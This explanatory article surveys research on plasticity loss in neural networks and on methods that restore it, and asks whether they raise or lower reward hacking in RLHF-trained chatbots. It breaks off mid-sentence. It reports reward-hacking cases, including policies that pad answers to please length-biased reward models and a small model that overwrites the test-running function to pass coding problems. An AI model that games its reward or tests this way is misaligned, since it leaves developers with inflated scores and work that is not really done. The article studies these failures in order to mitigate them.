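# Does restoring network plasticity help or hurt resistance to reward exploitation?

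## What are plasticity and reward exploitation?

Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network acts and receives a reward, which is a score for the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make high-reward actions more likely. Programs learned to beat the best human Go players this way, and developers now use the same method to turn raw language models into chatbots.

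A network that trains for a long time can lose plasticity, its ability to keep learning from new data or new targets. A network trained to maximize a reward can also learn to raise that reward in ways that don't help its designers, because the reward is usually an imperfect measure of what they want. Researchers call this reward exploitation or reward hacking. Engineers have ways to restore lost plasticity, but whether doing so reduces or increases reward exploitation is much less settled, because few studies measure both.

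### A chatbot that learns to write long answers

When a chatbot is being trained, the network that writes its answers is called the policy. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The reward comes from another network, the reward model, which reads a prompt and a finished answer and outputs a single number. Developers train the reward model on pairs of answers that people have compared. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(R(A) − R(B)), where R is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). If A scores one point higher than B, the probability that a person prefers A is about 73%.

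Now suppose the reward model overvalues length, which is a common defect. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) found a correlation of 0.533 between score and answer length in a standard reward model. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model, describes reward models that preferred longer outputs regardless of the quality of the reasoning. However, in tests on school mathematics problems, *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favoured wordy answers while some of the best recent ones penalised them.

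Many systems contain a further network, the critic, which predicts future reward and guides the policy's updates. Halfway through an answer, the critic estimates what score the finished text will get. If the score turns out higher than predicted, the algorithm makes the choices that led there more likely. The critic learns partly from its own later predictions, by a rule called temporal-difference learning:

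V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the predicted reward from the current state, r is the reward just received, V(s′) is the prediction one step later, γ discounts future reward and α sets the size of the correction. An accurate critic for the chatbot will predict high scores for answers that are already running long, so it reproduces the reward model's flaw.

Some chatbots are trained without a critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, instead samples several answers to the same prompt and credits each one with its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Chatbots also don't usually have a replay buffer, a store of past experience that the algorithm draws on repeatedly. Replay buffers are mostly used for agents that play video games or control simulated robots, and most of the evidence on plasticity comes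 from those agents. This difference matters when part of a network is erased, because the network can use a buffer to quickly relearn what it lost, as Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) point out in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

### Proxy reward and true reward

The reward model's score is the chatbot's proxy reward, the quantity that training maximises. A proxy can also be a test suite, a set of rules or another language model acting as judge. The true reward is what the designers want, which here is helpful answers, and no one can compute it directly. Reward exploitation means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not increase the true reward, or that reduce it.

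Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, ran an experiment very close to the example. They trained two open language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with GRPO against a public reward model. On the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto, the larger model's average answer grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. The smaller model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto rose from 66.6 to 85.8, but its score on another benchmark, Alpaca-Eval, fell from 40.1 to 33.9 while its answers there grew from 737 tokens to 1,993. Both benchmarks are stand-ins for the true reward, so their disagreement alone is weak evidence of exploitation. A comparison run gives stronger evidence. When the team scaled the reward down for long answers, the smaller model scored 85.9 on Arena-Hard-Auto with 1,377 tokens, against 85.8 with 2,374 tokens under ordinary training, so the extra thousand tokens did not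 raise the score. The experiment measured exploitation but not the networks' plasticity.

The chatbot's training as a whole goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers, which yields the SFT checkpoint (for "supervised fine-tuning"). Then they train the reward model on human comparisons, and finally they run reinforcement learning against it. To stop the policy from wandering too far, they subtract a KL penalty, a cost for the policy's output distribution moving away from that of a reference model, often the SFT checkpoint. Training maximises

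average proxy reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are and β sets the price of distance. The best possible policy under this objective, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write it out, gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(proxy reward/β). Consider two equally good answers that the reference model would write equally often, and let the longer one score a single point more. At β = 0.5 the optimal policy writes the longer one about seven times as often. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. The penalty limits how hard the policy leans on a flaw, and the flaw stays where it was.

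Overoptimisation is continuing to train after gains in the proxy reward stop improving the true reward. If the chatbot's early answers were too short, somewhat longer ones may help at first, but beyond some length the score keeps rising while the answers get worse for the reader. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a book on RLHF. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised chatbot would still get high scores from the reward model on new prompts, because it has learned the wrong measure well. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the problem worsens as the policy drifts from the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

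### What it means to lose plasticity

Plasticity loss is the decline, during training, of a network's ability to learn something new. It differs from forgetting, since a network can remember everything and still be unable to learn. Klein and colleagues define the loss by training the already trained network and a freshly initialised one on the same new task with the same fixed budget, then subtracting the fresh network's final error from the trained network's. A positive difference means the trained network has lost plasticity. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, instead measure the fraction of the initial error that a network can remove in a set number of steps, without comparing it to a fresh network.

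A network with random weights is a poor baseline for a chatbot, because it knows no language and will almost always learn more slowly. An earlier checkpoint of the same model makes a fairer comparison. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) made this comparison in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained language models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, five billion tokens at a time. After each full cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its error fell. Every model eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly, the two smallest right after the first cycle and an 83-million-parameter model only after the seventh. Extrapolating, they expect a billion-parameter model to show the effect after about 1.8 trillion tokens. A chatbot's reinforcement learning is usually far shorter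 than that, and the experiment involved no rewards, so the results don't show how much plasticity a model loses during RLHF.

Researchers partly understand why the ability declines. Changing targets are a likely cause, and a critic's targets change constantly because they contain its own predictions. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier on fixed labels and found that the number of inactive units fell. When they repeatedly reshuffled the labels, the number rose, with a jump at each reshuffle. More gradual change does less harm, according to *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026). But change cannot be the only cause, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found a decline in three small models trained on an unchanging mixture of the eight languages.

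### The usual signs, and how far to trust them

Testing plasticity directly requires an extra training run each time, so researchers often look for signs of plasticity loss inside the network. The reward curve is a poor guide because performance can look stable at first while the network deteriorates, as *AltNet* (2025) reports for robot-control agents.

The most widely studied symptom of plasticity loss is the dormant neuron. Sokar and colleagues score each unit by dividing its average absolute activation by the average for its whole layer, and call it dormant if the score is at or below a threshold τ. If a layer averages 2.0 and one unit averages 0.1, that unit's score is 0.05, so it is dormant at τ = 0.1 but not at τ = 0.025. The same paper uses both thresholds, so counts from different experiments may not be comparable. The dormancy ratio is the share of units outside the final layer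 that are dormant. This ratio misses units that fire on every input. *Load Balancing Neurons* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2026) points out that such units only pass on a linear signal, so they add no flexibility even though they are active.

Effective rank measures how many independent directions the network's internal features use. Klein and colleagues define it using the singular values of the feature matrix, which are the strengths of its separate directions. The effective rank is how many of the largest values are needed to reach a set share, say 99%, of the sum of all the singular values. When the rank falls, the network represents different situations by similar features and has trouble giving those situations different values.

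Weights also tend to grow. In networks with normalisation layers, which rescale signals, doubling all the affected weights leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient, which is used to update each weight. Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026), in *SingularClip*, describe the result as a learning rate that decays although nobody lowered it. Gradients can shrink for other reasons too. For example, a dead unit passes none back. A network with vanishing gradients barely changes, however large its error. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) treats gradient decay as the fundamental mechanism of plasticity loss in reinforcement learning.

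These signs correlate with plasticity loss but need not cause it. In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained 128 agents on small tasks built from image datasets and tested directly how well each could fit new targets. For each of weight size, feature rank, weight rank and inactive units, they found one task where the measure rose with plasticity and another where it fell. The signs also contradict each other. In *PRIME* (2026), a study of drones that provide emergency communications, the untreated agents had more dormant neurons than the treated ones (40–45% against 10–18%) but also had higher feature rank. In the multilingual experiment, the 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity, although its share of dormant neurons stopped rising after the fifth cycle.

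Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, proved that high feature rank does not guarantee that a network can learn. They constructed a small network, which they acknowledge is artificial, whose features have high rank but whose gradient on a particular task is exactly zero, so it cannot learn that task at any learning rate or in any number of steps. Kastner and colleagues make the best case for a real cause of plasticity loss, uneven singular values. They initialised networks with more or less uneven singular values, holding the overall weight size constant, and the more uneven networks took longer to fit the same images. Uneven singular values can therefore slow learning, but the experiment does not show that they explain most cases. A study that reports only a dormancy ratio has measured a symptom, and its claims about plasticity are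 inferences.

### Two opposed hypotheses

Restoring plasticity may weaken resistance to reward exploitation, because nothing in the training signal distinguishes a flaw in the reward from the patterns the designers intended. If the chatbot has lost some of its ability to learn before discovering that a redundant summary at the end of each answer earns extra points, restoring that ability would help it find and exploit the flaw sooner.

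Restoring plasticity may also help by reducing primacy bias, which is overfitting to early experience in a way that damages later learning. The chatbot might learn in its first days that longer answers are better, when that was true, and then be unable to revise the habit. Removing the early overfitting would let it do so. Klein and colleagues note that the field has moved away from early overfitting as an explanation, towards measurable properties of the network. Bordne and Biedenkapp offer a rival explanation. In their hardest noisy control tasks, the main failure was that the critic's predicted values grew out of control. A treatment that prevents this can improve an agent for reasons that have little to do with a gradual loss of plasticity.

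The other route is corrected feedback. The MiniMax team watched for length-seeking during training and recalibrated the reward model when it appeared, which helps only if the policy can still change. But a policy that responds to a correction may respond badly. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to the reward of a small Llama model, its answers got shorter but also became overconfident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. The policy had readily learned from the new reward, including the parts that were still wrong. Neither team measured plasticity, so the link is an inference, but the results suggest that both hypotheses can hold for the same network. Its readiness to learn can help it exploit a flawed reward and also help it recover once the reward is properly corrected.

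### Capacity, speed and duration

What a network can represent, how fast it can learn, and how long it trains are easy to confuse. Lyle and colleagues give the clearest case for distinguishing capacity from plasticity. A network with a billion parameters may be able to represent a vast range of functions, but if all its units are saturated, gradient descent cannot reach them. Plasticity concerns how readily training can reach those functions. In the learning curves they examined, networks that had lost plasticity learned new targets more slowly but did not level off at a worse result. Wang and colleagues' construction shows that a network can also become completely unable to learn.

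Training duration can also confound the comparison. If restoring plasticity only makes learning faster, a chatbot with restored plasticity may produce the same long answers and inflated score after 500 updates as one without it would after 1,000. Comparing the two at 500 updates would make plasticity look like a cause of exploitation when it only made the same exploitation happen sooner. A better evaluation also compares the two policies' true reward at equal proxy reward or equal KL distance from the reference model.

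## What do resets and related methods do to a network?

A newly initialised network learns readily, so most methods for restoring plasticity move some part of a trained network back towards its initial condition. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) interprets many of them as partial attempts to recover a state in which signals pass through each layer without growing or fading. The methods differ in how much learned behaviour they remove. A method that leaves a learned exploit in place can affect only what the network learns next.

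### Resetting whole layers

The bluntest method replaces weights with new random ones. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this at regular intervals to the last few layers of an agent's networks:

θ ← ψ, with ψ drawn from the distribution that supplied the original weights

Here θ stands for the weights being replaced. They reset a different number of layers in each agent. In an agent for Atari games, they replaced only the last of five layers, every 20,000 steps. In an agent that controlled simulated robots from numerical readings, they replaced every layer of every network, every 200,000 steps. They also cleared the optimiser statistics for those weights, which are running averages of past gradients that set the size and direction of each update.

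A full reset erases everything the network has learned, including any exploit. In these experiments, the agent kept its replay buffer and relearned from it. On one easy task, it returned to its earlier performance within a few thousand steps, whereas emptying the buffer at each reset badly hurt performance. In another experiment, a freshly initialised agent improved quickly when given the buffer of an agent that had overfitted and was performing poorly. This shows that the overfitted agent had collected good enough data but its network could no longer use it.

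However, the buffer also holds the proxy rewards that the old agent collected. If some of those rewards are wrong, a fresh network can relearn the exploit from them, though a chatbot usually has no such buffer.

### Recycling single neurons

Sokar and colleagues proposed a more selective method called ReDo, for "recycling dormant neurons". At intervals, the algorithm computes every neuron's dormancy score on a batch of data. For each neuron that scores at or below the threshold τ, it draws new incoming weights from the original distribution and sets the outgoing weights to zero. The neuron then contributes nothing to the output until training changes its outgoing weights. This reset leaves the network's output unchanged when τ = 0 and changes it slightly when τ is small.

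The same team also deleted dormant neurons during training, and the agent performed as well as before. ReDo therefore overwrites units that were doing almost nothing, so it can't directly remove a learned exploit, which depends on active neurons. It adds spare capacity to learn something new, which could be a better behaviour or another exploit.

Low activation is a poor guide in some newer architectures. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, kept ReDo's procedure but changed the score to

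average gradient magnitude at the neuron ÷ average gradient magnitude across its layer

In a robot-control network with normalisation layers and residual connections, which let signals skip layers, ReDo missed neurons that had stopped receiving useful gradients and reset others that were still learning. Choosing neurons by the gradient score could alter behaviour more, though, because a neuron with a small gradient may still be sending a strong signal, and zeroing its outgoing weights removes that signal. The method in *PRIME* avoids this by resetting only neurons that are both inactive and without gradient, in the policy and the critic.

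### Shrinking the weights and adding noise

Shrink-and-perturb comes from supervised learning. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that image classifiers trained first on half of a dataset and then on all of it did worse on new images than classifiers trained on all of it from scratch. Their remedy, applied before the second round of training, was

θ ← sθ + ε

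where s is a factor between 0 and 1 and ε is random noise. In practice they took the noise from a freshly initialised network and scaled it down. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) writes the rule with separate factors for the old and the fresh weights, while Klein and colleagues give a common version in which the two factors add up to one. One Atari agent they describe keeps about 80% of the old weights in its early layers and fully resets the last ones.

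Shrinking a network's weights mostly reduces its confidence. In a network of L layers with no bias terms or normalisation, built from ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones, multiplying all the weights by s multiplies the outputs by s^L, so their ranking stays the same. Suppose a three-layer policy chooses a padded answer over a concise one with 98% probability, which corresponds to a gap of 4 between their scores. With s = 0.5 the gap becomes 4 × 0.125 = 0.5, and the probability falls to 62%. The policy now produces the concise answer far more often, but the padded answer is still more likely, and training with a reward model that overvalues length will raise its probability again. Noise can change the ranking, and so can shrinking in networks with features such as bias terms. One of Ash and Adams's networks with bias terms kept its accuracy until s fell below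 0.6.

### Pulling weights towards their starting values

Regenerative regularisation works continuously. Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, add a penalty to the training loss L:

L(θ) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here θ₀ is the vector of initial weights and λ sets the strength of the pull. They call the method L2 Init. Ordinary L2 regularisation, which is closely related to weight decay, has the same form but pulls towards zero. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate η, each step becomes

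θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ + ηλθ₀ − η∇L(θ)

if λ absorbs the factor of two from differentiating the square. The first two terms look like a very gentle shrink-and-perturb on every step, with the original weights in place of fresh noise. The resemblance breaks down with Adam, the optimiser in most of their experiments.

The method did much worse when the team drew a new random target at every step instead of keeping it fixed, and it lost plasticity on two of the three problems they tried. They measured plasticity directly, as the network's average accuracy while it learned each of a long series of image-classification tasks. The experiments involved no rewards, so they couldn't measure exploitation.

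### One weight under three treatments

Consider a single weight that began at 0.2 and has reached 3.0.

A full reset discards the 3.0 and draws a new value. If the layer's weights originally lay between −0.25 and 0.25, the new value might be −0.1. The usual reset doesn't restore the old initial value, so the weight would return to 0.2 only by coincidence.

Shrink-and-perturb with a factor of 0.5 halves the weight to 1.5, then adds noise. If the noise is half of the same fresh draw, or −0.05, the new weight is 1.5 − 0.05 = 1.45.

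One step of regenerative regularisation barely moves the weight. Kumar and colleagues selected η = 0.01 and λ = 0.01 for three of their five problems under plain gradient descent. With these values, one step pulls the weight toward 0.2 by 0.0001 × (3.0 − 0.2) = 0.00028. If the training loss does not also change it, the weight becomes 2.99972, and it takes about 6,900 steps to cover half the distance back to 0.2.

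The training loss usually acts on the weight too. At 3.0 the penalty contributes a gradient of 0.01 × 2.8 = 0.028, so a loss gradient of −0.028 is enough to hold the weight there. The loss holds weights that help earn the proxy reward in place in the same way, even if the reward is flawed. The penalty therefore mostly pulls back weights that the current reward doesn't depend on. Removing an exploit that earns high reward would take a much larger λ, which would also hold back useful learning.

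### Adding fresh weights beside the old ones

Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, found a way to supply fresh weights without disturbing what the network already computes. They freeze the last layers, or head, and add two identical copies of a new random head. Only one copy trains. The output becomes

h(x; θ) + h(x; θ′₁) − h(x; θ′₂)

where θ is the frozen old head, θ′₁ the trainable copy and θ′₂ the frozen copy. Suppose the old head predicts a value of 7 and each new head outputs 2. The prediction is still 7 + 2 − 2 = 7. If training then raises the trainable head's output to 3.5, the prediction becomes 8.5. The total number of weights grows but the number of trainable ones doesn't, and the method needs no replay buffer.

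Plasticity injection was designed to diagnose plasticity loss, but it is also unusually well suited to studying exploitation because it does not immediately change the agent's behaviour. An ordinary reset does, so the agent might find an exploit simply by trying new actions. If exploitation rises faster after injection than in an untreated copy of the agent, the added ability to learn is the most likely explanation.

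*Neuroplastic Expansion in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2024) grows a small network gradually, adding the connections with the largest gradients and pruning dormant neurons as they appear.

### Clipping singular values and favouring recent data

SingularClip, the method of Kastner and colleagues, acts on whole weight matrices. It factors each matrix W as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, and periodically forces those values into the range from 1/c to c:

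W ← U clip(Σ, 1/c, c) Vᵀ

With c = 2, singular values of 3, 1 and 0.01 become 2, 1 and 0.5. The team proved that this is the smallest change to the matrix, measured by the sum of squared changes to its entries, that brings every singular value into the range. They argue that a full reset discards more than necessary. But a small change to the matrix can still affect behaviour. Raising 0.01 to 0.5 makes the layer respond fifty times more strongly to a direction that previously had almost no effect on its output, and they note that tighter clipping can cause a larger drop in performance.

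Sample weight decay, from *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, leaves the network's weights alone despite its name. It changes how often training draws each experience from the replay buffer, in proportion to

max(w_min, 1 − age/T)

where T is the number of steps over which the weighting declines and w_min is a floor. If T is a million steps, training draws an experience that is 250,000 steps old three-quarters as often as a new one. The aim is to strengthen the gradient from recent data. If engineers had repaired a faulty reward, the method would also make the old, wrong rewards fade sooner. It would do nothing about a reward that was still wrong.

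### Three questions to ask of any reset

Some procedures called resets leave the trained network's weights unchanged. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a "reference reset" replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy. ProRL, described in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), does the same and also clears the optimiser state. In *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024), a reset means going back to a partly written text and continuing from there.

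To tell such procedures apart, ask which network changes, where its weights go and what memory survives.

*Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applied plasticity injection to the policy and the critic separately on two simulated robot tasks, and concluded that the critic's loss of plasticity was the main cause of slow learning. Which network is reset should matter for exploitation too. If engineers reset the chatbot's policy but keep a critic that has learned to predict high scores for long answers, the critic will steer the new policy towards long answers. If they reset only the critic, the policy will still produce long answers, and the new critic will learn the same flaw from the same reward model.

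Reset methods differ in the values they return the weights to. Resetting to random values can work for a small robot controller, which can relearn in minutes or hours, but a chatbot would lose its ability to use language. Developers can instead reset the chatbot's policy to the pretrained model or the SFT checkpoint, which removes everything it learned from reinforcement learning, good and bad. They can also move the weights to a running average of their recent values, which undoes only part of the training.

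A reset network can relearn its old behaviour from a replay buffer or an old critic. Optimiser statistics kept through the reset also bias the first updates in the old direction, though their effect is shorter-lived. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which clearing the optimiser state alone failed to prevent plasticity loss. None of these methods changes the reward model, so the network can find the same flaw again.

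| Method | What changes | Where the weights go | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer reset | Last layers or all layers of the critic, the policy or both | New random values | Replay buffer and any untouched layers |
| ReDo | Dormant neurons | Random incoming weights, zero outgoing weights | Active neurons and replay buffer |
| Shrink-and-perturb | All weights in the chosen layers | Part of the way to random values | A weakened form of the learned behaviour |
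| Regenerative regularisation | All weights, a little at each step | Towards their own initial values | Weights that the training loss supports |
| Plasticity injection | The head | The old head freezes and a new one trains beside it | Every prediction at the moment of injection |
| SingularClip | Weight matrices | The nearest matrix within the allowed range | Moderate singular values and all singular directions |
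| Sample weight decay | Sampling from the buffer | No change | The whole network and the buffer |
| Reference reset | The reference model in the KL penalty | The reference becomes the current policy | The policy's weights and the reward model |

### When the initial weights already hold a behaviour

In a network trained from scratch, θ₀ is random, so a penalty that pulls the weights towards it may restore the ability to learn but doesn't favour any sensible behaviour. For a chatbot in reinforcement learning, θ₀ is normally the SFT checkpoint, which already answers questions at a reasonable length, so the same penalty also pulls the policy back towards those answers.

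*Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) used the penalty to preserve what image networks had learned in pretraining. It set the pretrained weights as the target and found this much more effective than the usual penalty, which pulls weights towards zero.

Kumar and colleagues trained networks on 20 image tasks in turn, using either L2 Init, which pulls weights towards their random starting values, or elastic weight consolidation, which pulls them towards the values reached at the end of earlier tasks. Average accuracy during learning was 81.1% with L2 Init and 75.8% with elastic weight consolidation. By the end, accuracy on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 63.4 percentage points with L2 Init and 39.0 points with elastic weight consolidation. They didn't tune either method for this test, so the exact gaps mean little, but their direction fits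 the theory that a pull towards random weights favours new learning while a pull towards trained weights protects old behaviour.

This double role makes some experiments hard to interpret. If a chatbot exploits its reward model less when engineers add a pull towards the SFT checkpoint, better plasticity might be the reason, but the restraint on behaviour could explain the whole effect. Plasticity injection would be a useful comparison because it adds learning ability without any such pull. Another is 2-Wasserstein regularisation, which Klein and colleagues describe as L2 Init with the weights sorted by size. If two weights in a layer start at 0.2 and 3.0 and then swap values, the L2 Init penalty is λ × 15.68, while the sorted version's penalty is zero. The sorted version would keep the chatbot's weights at their original sizes but leave its behaviour much freer to change.

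The starting point may also be trustworthy but hard to train further. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that language models given too much supervised fine-tuning often improved little in later reinforcement learning. These models were overconfident about their next token, and the team attributes the failure to lost plasticity. Pulling a policy back to such a checkpoint would restrain it without helping it learn. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that models pretrained with stronger weight decay gained more from later fine-tuning, sometimes even when they performed worse before it.

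### A pull on weights and a penalty on outputs

For a chatbot, the pull towards the SFT checkpoint looks much like the KL penalty. Both keep the policy near a trusted model, and both lead training to a compromise between that model and the reward, including the reward's flaws. For the KL penalty, this compromise is the optimal policy described earlier. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that maximising reward minus the penalty is equivalent to minimising the policy's KL divergence from that optimal policy.

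The two measure distance differently, though. If a ReLU neuron has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, changing them to 2 and 0.5 leaves the network's function unchanged. The squared distance in weight space is 1.25, but the KL divergence is zero. Lowering the bias on the chatbot's end-of-answer token by 1.12 also gives a squared distance of about 1.25. But at a point in an answer where the chatbot had a 50% chance of stopping, that chance falls to 25%, and the KL divergence there is about 0.13. The weight penalty is therefore about the same for a harmless change as for one that makes answers longer.

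That is a good reason to prefer the KL penalty for restraining behaviour, and there is some evidence that output distance tracks changes in what a model can do. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence from the original model on a new task governs how much the model forgets of its earlier abilities. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets. Both studies measured forgetting, so they are only indirect evidence about exploitation. The KL penalty can also miss changes in behaviour on other prompts, because training computes it on the answers the policy writes to the training prompts. A pull on the weights applies regardless of the prompt, so it may give some protection to behaviour that training never samples.

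The KL penalty does little to restore plasticity. A completely dormant neuron has no effect on the output, so the penalty gives it no gradient and it stays dormant, whereas regenerative regularisation moves its weights back towards values from which it could learn. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, reinforcement learning with a fixed reference can stall after a few hundred steps because the accumulated penalty overwhelms the useful gradient. This can look like plasticity loss, but the policy may still be fully able to learn, and changing the reference could let training progress again without first altering the policy's weights.

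## Does more learning capacity mean more exploitation?

A network that can learn more can also learn more exploits, so restoring its plasticity should make exploitation worse. Part of this argument has been proved mathematically, but the best-known experiments on the rest varied a model's size or general ability without measuring its plasticity.

### What a larger set of policies guarantees

For a policy π, let g(π) be its average proxy reward minus its average true reward, with both on the same scale. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, proves that if every policy in set A also belongs to set B, then

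largest gap g in A ≤ largest gap g in B

The proof is that B also contains the worst policy in A. For example, if engineers raise the chatbot's length limit from 500 tokens to 2,000, it can still write every answer it could write before, so the worst possible mismatch between score and quality can only stay the same or grow.

Wahi warns that training won't necessarily find a worse exploit in the larger set. A search through that set may miss a bad policy that a more directed search through the smaller set finds quickly. *Steering RL Training*, a project on reward hacking in code, illustrates how much the search matters. The team gave Qwen3-4B, a small language model, programming problems that it could either solve or cheat on by overwriting the function that ran the tests. Before training, it cheated or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. At that rate, with 256 answers per training step, an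 attempt appears about once every four steps. The exploit was within reach from the start, but it took 80 to 100 steps to become more common than correct solutions.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates an older theorem by Skalse and colleagues that also connects exploitation to the size of the policy set. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If the policy set contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every small variation on it, then two rewards are hackable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them is constant. On a finite set, apart from a degenerate case, some proxy always differs from the true reward without reversing any ranking. Restricting the choice to a few policies can therefore make some imperfect rewards safe.

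Plasticity loss doesn't restrict what a network can represent, so Wahi's proposition applies to it only if the sets contain the policies that training can reach within some budget, say 1,000 updates. After a full reset, the chatbot may reach policies that the old network could not have learned within that budget, but it may also be unable to return to policies that the old network was close to, including its exploits. In that case, neither set contains the other, and the proposition doesn't determine which has the worse gap.

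### Sudden shifts in small agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made the first systematic attempt to relate exploitation to capability. They built four environments with flawed rewards and tested nine proxies. They varied the agent's network size, how finely it could choose its actions, the noise in its observations and its training time. With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. With four, the agent's behavior changed qualitatively past some threshold, and the true reward dropped sharply.

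One of these environments was a motorway with a slip road, where the agent controlled some of the cars. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Larger networks learned to stop their own cars on the slip road. Traffic already on the motorway then kept moving fast, but the average journey got longer.

The experiments measured exploitation but not plasticity, and one of the four dimensions, training time, fits the plasticity argument badly. Agents that train for longer have had more updates in which to find an exploit, but they have usually also lost more plasticity. If they exploit more, greater plasticity is unlikely to be the reason.

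### The overoptimisation curve

Pan and colleagues knew the true reward because they had written it themselves. For language models, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then trained policies against the proxies and recorded the gold score along the way. With d = √KL, where KL is the divergence of the trained policy from its starting point, the gold score in reinforcement learning followed

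R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the gains turn into losses. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a height of β × d. If α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is about 20, and returns to zero at about 148. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.3, the peak rises to 3.09 and moves to a KL divergence of about 106. Gao and colleagues found that β fell as the reward model grew, and that they could hold α constant.

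"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters trained against the same reward model. Unexpectedly, the larger policy didn't overoptimise faster. It started with a better gold score and gained less, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. The paper compared only two policy sizes. The larger policy also moved less from its starting point in the same number of steps, so the comparison can't show what happens when a policy learns faster.

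Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested more sizes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, with a weak language model checking each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they measured what share of the policy's newly credited criteria three stronger judges unanimously rejected. This share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes, so the size of the policy made almost no difference. The quality of the checker made a large difference. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter policy with a stronger checker, the share stayed between 15% and 21% and showed no upward trend.

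Policy size did matter in one part of a study of story writing. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters using a 4-billion-parameter judge that picked the better of two stories. When the judge reasoned before choosing, the largest policy reached the highest gold rating of all, but it peaked at about step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320, and the two smallest at about step 460, near the end of the run. When the judge answered without reasoning, the largest policy again did best but kept improving until step 450. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but say they can't identify a mechanism from their data.

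This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who located the peak by KL divergence rather than training step. A policy that follows the same path twice as fast will peak in half the steps but at the same KL divergence. However, speed can't fully explain the result, because the largest policy also peaked higher.

Low capacity also causes problems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The same formula fitted the results, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score. Smaller models and models with a tighter KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. A model that can't learn what makes an answer good may learn to write longer answers instead.

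There is also a limit on useful optimisation that has nothing to do with how well the policy learns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analysed a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution. They proved that the average gain in true reward is at most

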